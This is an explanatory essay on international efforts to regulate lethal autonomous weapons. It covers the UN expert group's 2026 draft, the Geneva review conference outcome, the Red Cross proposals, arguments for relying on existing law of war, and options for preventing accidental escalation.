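A new government can change national policy, and one country's policy does not bind its rivals. States have therefore spent more than a decade discussing international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban blinding lasers and restrict other weapons, including mines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

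A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. A December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on 4 September 2026 that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose or its main function. A supply robot with a gun that can find and shoot targets by itself would therefore count, even if its owners bought it to carry food.

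His explanation also distinguishes two similar situations. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and fire a missile that selects among its vehicles, the officers have determined the group of targets. If they tell the missile only to look for tanks, the system determines which tanks to attack, so it falls within the characterisation.

The group adopted its report that day after late changes. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions. RBC-Ukraine reports that their delegations spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting the following week at which Austria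 complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States called the agreed paragraphs on human judgement and control critical advances.

In a reservation recorded in the United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the text to allow a weapon to perform autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is only Turkey's view, and Turkey did not specify whether self-protection meant, for example, turning away from a missile or shooting at whoever launched it.

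The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was among the nine that abstained.

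On the first day of the Geneva conference, 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. It was still holding up a decision that Friday, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding document, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted binding rules within a year.

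Early on Saturday 21 November the parties agreed to let the experts continue for two more years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and it was replaced with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, Anews reports. The instrument could become a binding protocol or remain a set of guidelines.

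Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The wording commits states to producing a text, not just to more discussion. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026.

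States that want a treaty could negotiate it through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but the countries making the most advanced weapons might refuse to join the treaty. South Africa, which supports negotiations, and India, which wants more deliberation, both warned in September against splitting the work between several forums. A treaty without the major military powers could still stigmatise some weapons and restrict its members' exports, but it would not apply to a confrontation between two powers that had not joined.

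### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people directly. It recommends that states restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

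The August working paper gives exact wording for parts of this that the experts' draft lacked. Under its terms, states could not develop or use weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person. A gun that fires when its camera detects a human outline would be illegal, however accurate the camera. The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could reliably spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering. Like the remote operators in Ukraine, the software would have to recognise a surrender, even in smoke or when a man could not raise his hands because his arm was broken.

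The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. The law of war also lets armies attack civilian objects that currently serve a military purpose, such as a bus carrying soldiers. But the bus may go back to carrying schoolchildren after an officer activates the weapon and before it strikes, while a tank remains a military object.

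These proposals would not prevent every mistake. In 2003 the Patriot crews intended to hit missiles, which are military by nature, but the software misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles. A ban on targeting people would not have helped, because the system was not designed to target people. The requirement of predictability is more relevant, but states would have to agree on what error rate makes a weapon's effects unpredictable.

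### The case for existing law

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already covers these problems. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and it requires armies to take precautions against such harm. These rules apply whether a soldier, a missile or an autonomous robot does the damage. A commander already breaks the law by releasing a weapon that cannot distinguish a school bus from a troop carrier in a street where both are likely.

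Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also says the weapons can reduce harm to civilians. India asked states not to stigmatise new technologies and pointed out that countries face different threats. Le Poidevin says the United States favours something closer to guidelines, because existing law already governs how wars are fought.

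The case against new rules has some merit. A badly worded ban could prohibit a useful defence against incoming missiles, and a detailed technical rule could soon be out of date. New rules also cannot make a government comply if it is already willing to break the existing ones.

Existing law is weakest on what a commander must know before activating an autonomous weapon. The law forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, but she may not know what the weapon will strike, or when. She can make a reasonable estimate of the harm if she activates it for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not if she sends it over a city for a week. The general rules don't specify where between these cases she must stop. The Red Cross's proposed limits on time and area would make this clearer, and engineers could build them into the weapon. However, the limits would also forbid some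 attacks that a careful commander could have carried out lawfully.

The late deletions in September are also evidence that some governments think existing law allows more autonomy than others do, so states disagree about more than whether to write down rules they already follow. If everyone accepted that existing law requires a person to check AI-selected targets, there would be little reason to remove that sentence.

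### Which rules address escalation?

An uncrewed warship that fires on a rival's crewed frigate during a blockade could start a war, even if it hits only a military object and harms no civilians. The law of war governs how the two sides fight from then on, but whether either was entitled to start shooting depends on a separate body of law, chiefly the UN Charter, which allows states to defend themselves against an armed attack. Neither the Geneva draft nor the Red Cross proposals concentrate on the decision to start shooting.

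| Rule | What it mainly controls | Effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of products | Mostly indirect, though robots must respond appropriately to people |
| China's register | Identification | Helps to establish afterwards which robot was involved |
| Makers' pledge | Weapons on general-purpose robots | Makes a quarrel less likely to become lethal |
| San Francisco's ban | Deadly force by police robots | Direct, because it sets a ceiling on force |
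| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement and unintended attacks | Direct for accidental escalation, weak for inadvertent escalation |
| Red Cross proposals | Targets, predictability and scale of use | Limit how far one mistake can spread |

Directive 3000.09 mainly addresses accidents. A weapon that must stop outside its assigned area or time period is less likely to keep fighting after its commander has lost track of it. But the directive helps little if the weapon works as intended and the other side misunderstands what it is doing, as happened in RAND's wargame.

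An older agreement, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, deals with misunderstanding more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it after a series of collisions and near-misses between their forces. It forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, required them to use recognised signals, and set up regular meetings where naval officers could discuss what had gone wrong. It did not limit how many ships either side could build or what weapons they could carry.

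A similar agreement for uncrewed systems could set minimum distances and a standard warning before an armed vessel fires. It could require states to tell each other quickly when a machine malfunctions. It might also forbid an uncrewed vessel from firing on a crewed one merely to save itself, which would preserve the advantage of having nobody aboard. The United States made a modest suggestion in this direction at the September meeting, proposing voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, partly to build confidence between them.

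Such rules would be easier for rivals to accept than a ban, because each side wants to avoid a war it did not choose. They would be difficult to verify, because a state could claim a malfunction after a deliberate attack. A navy that promised never to defend an uncrewed vessel with lethal force would also encourage its rival to board it. The promise might therefore have to allow warning shots, disabling fire or help from a crewed ship nearby.
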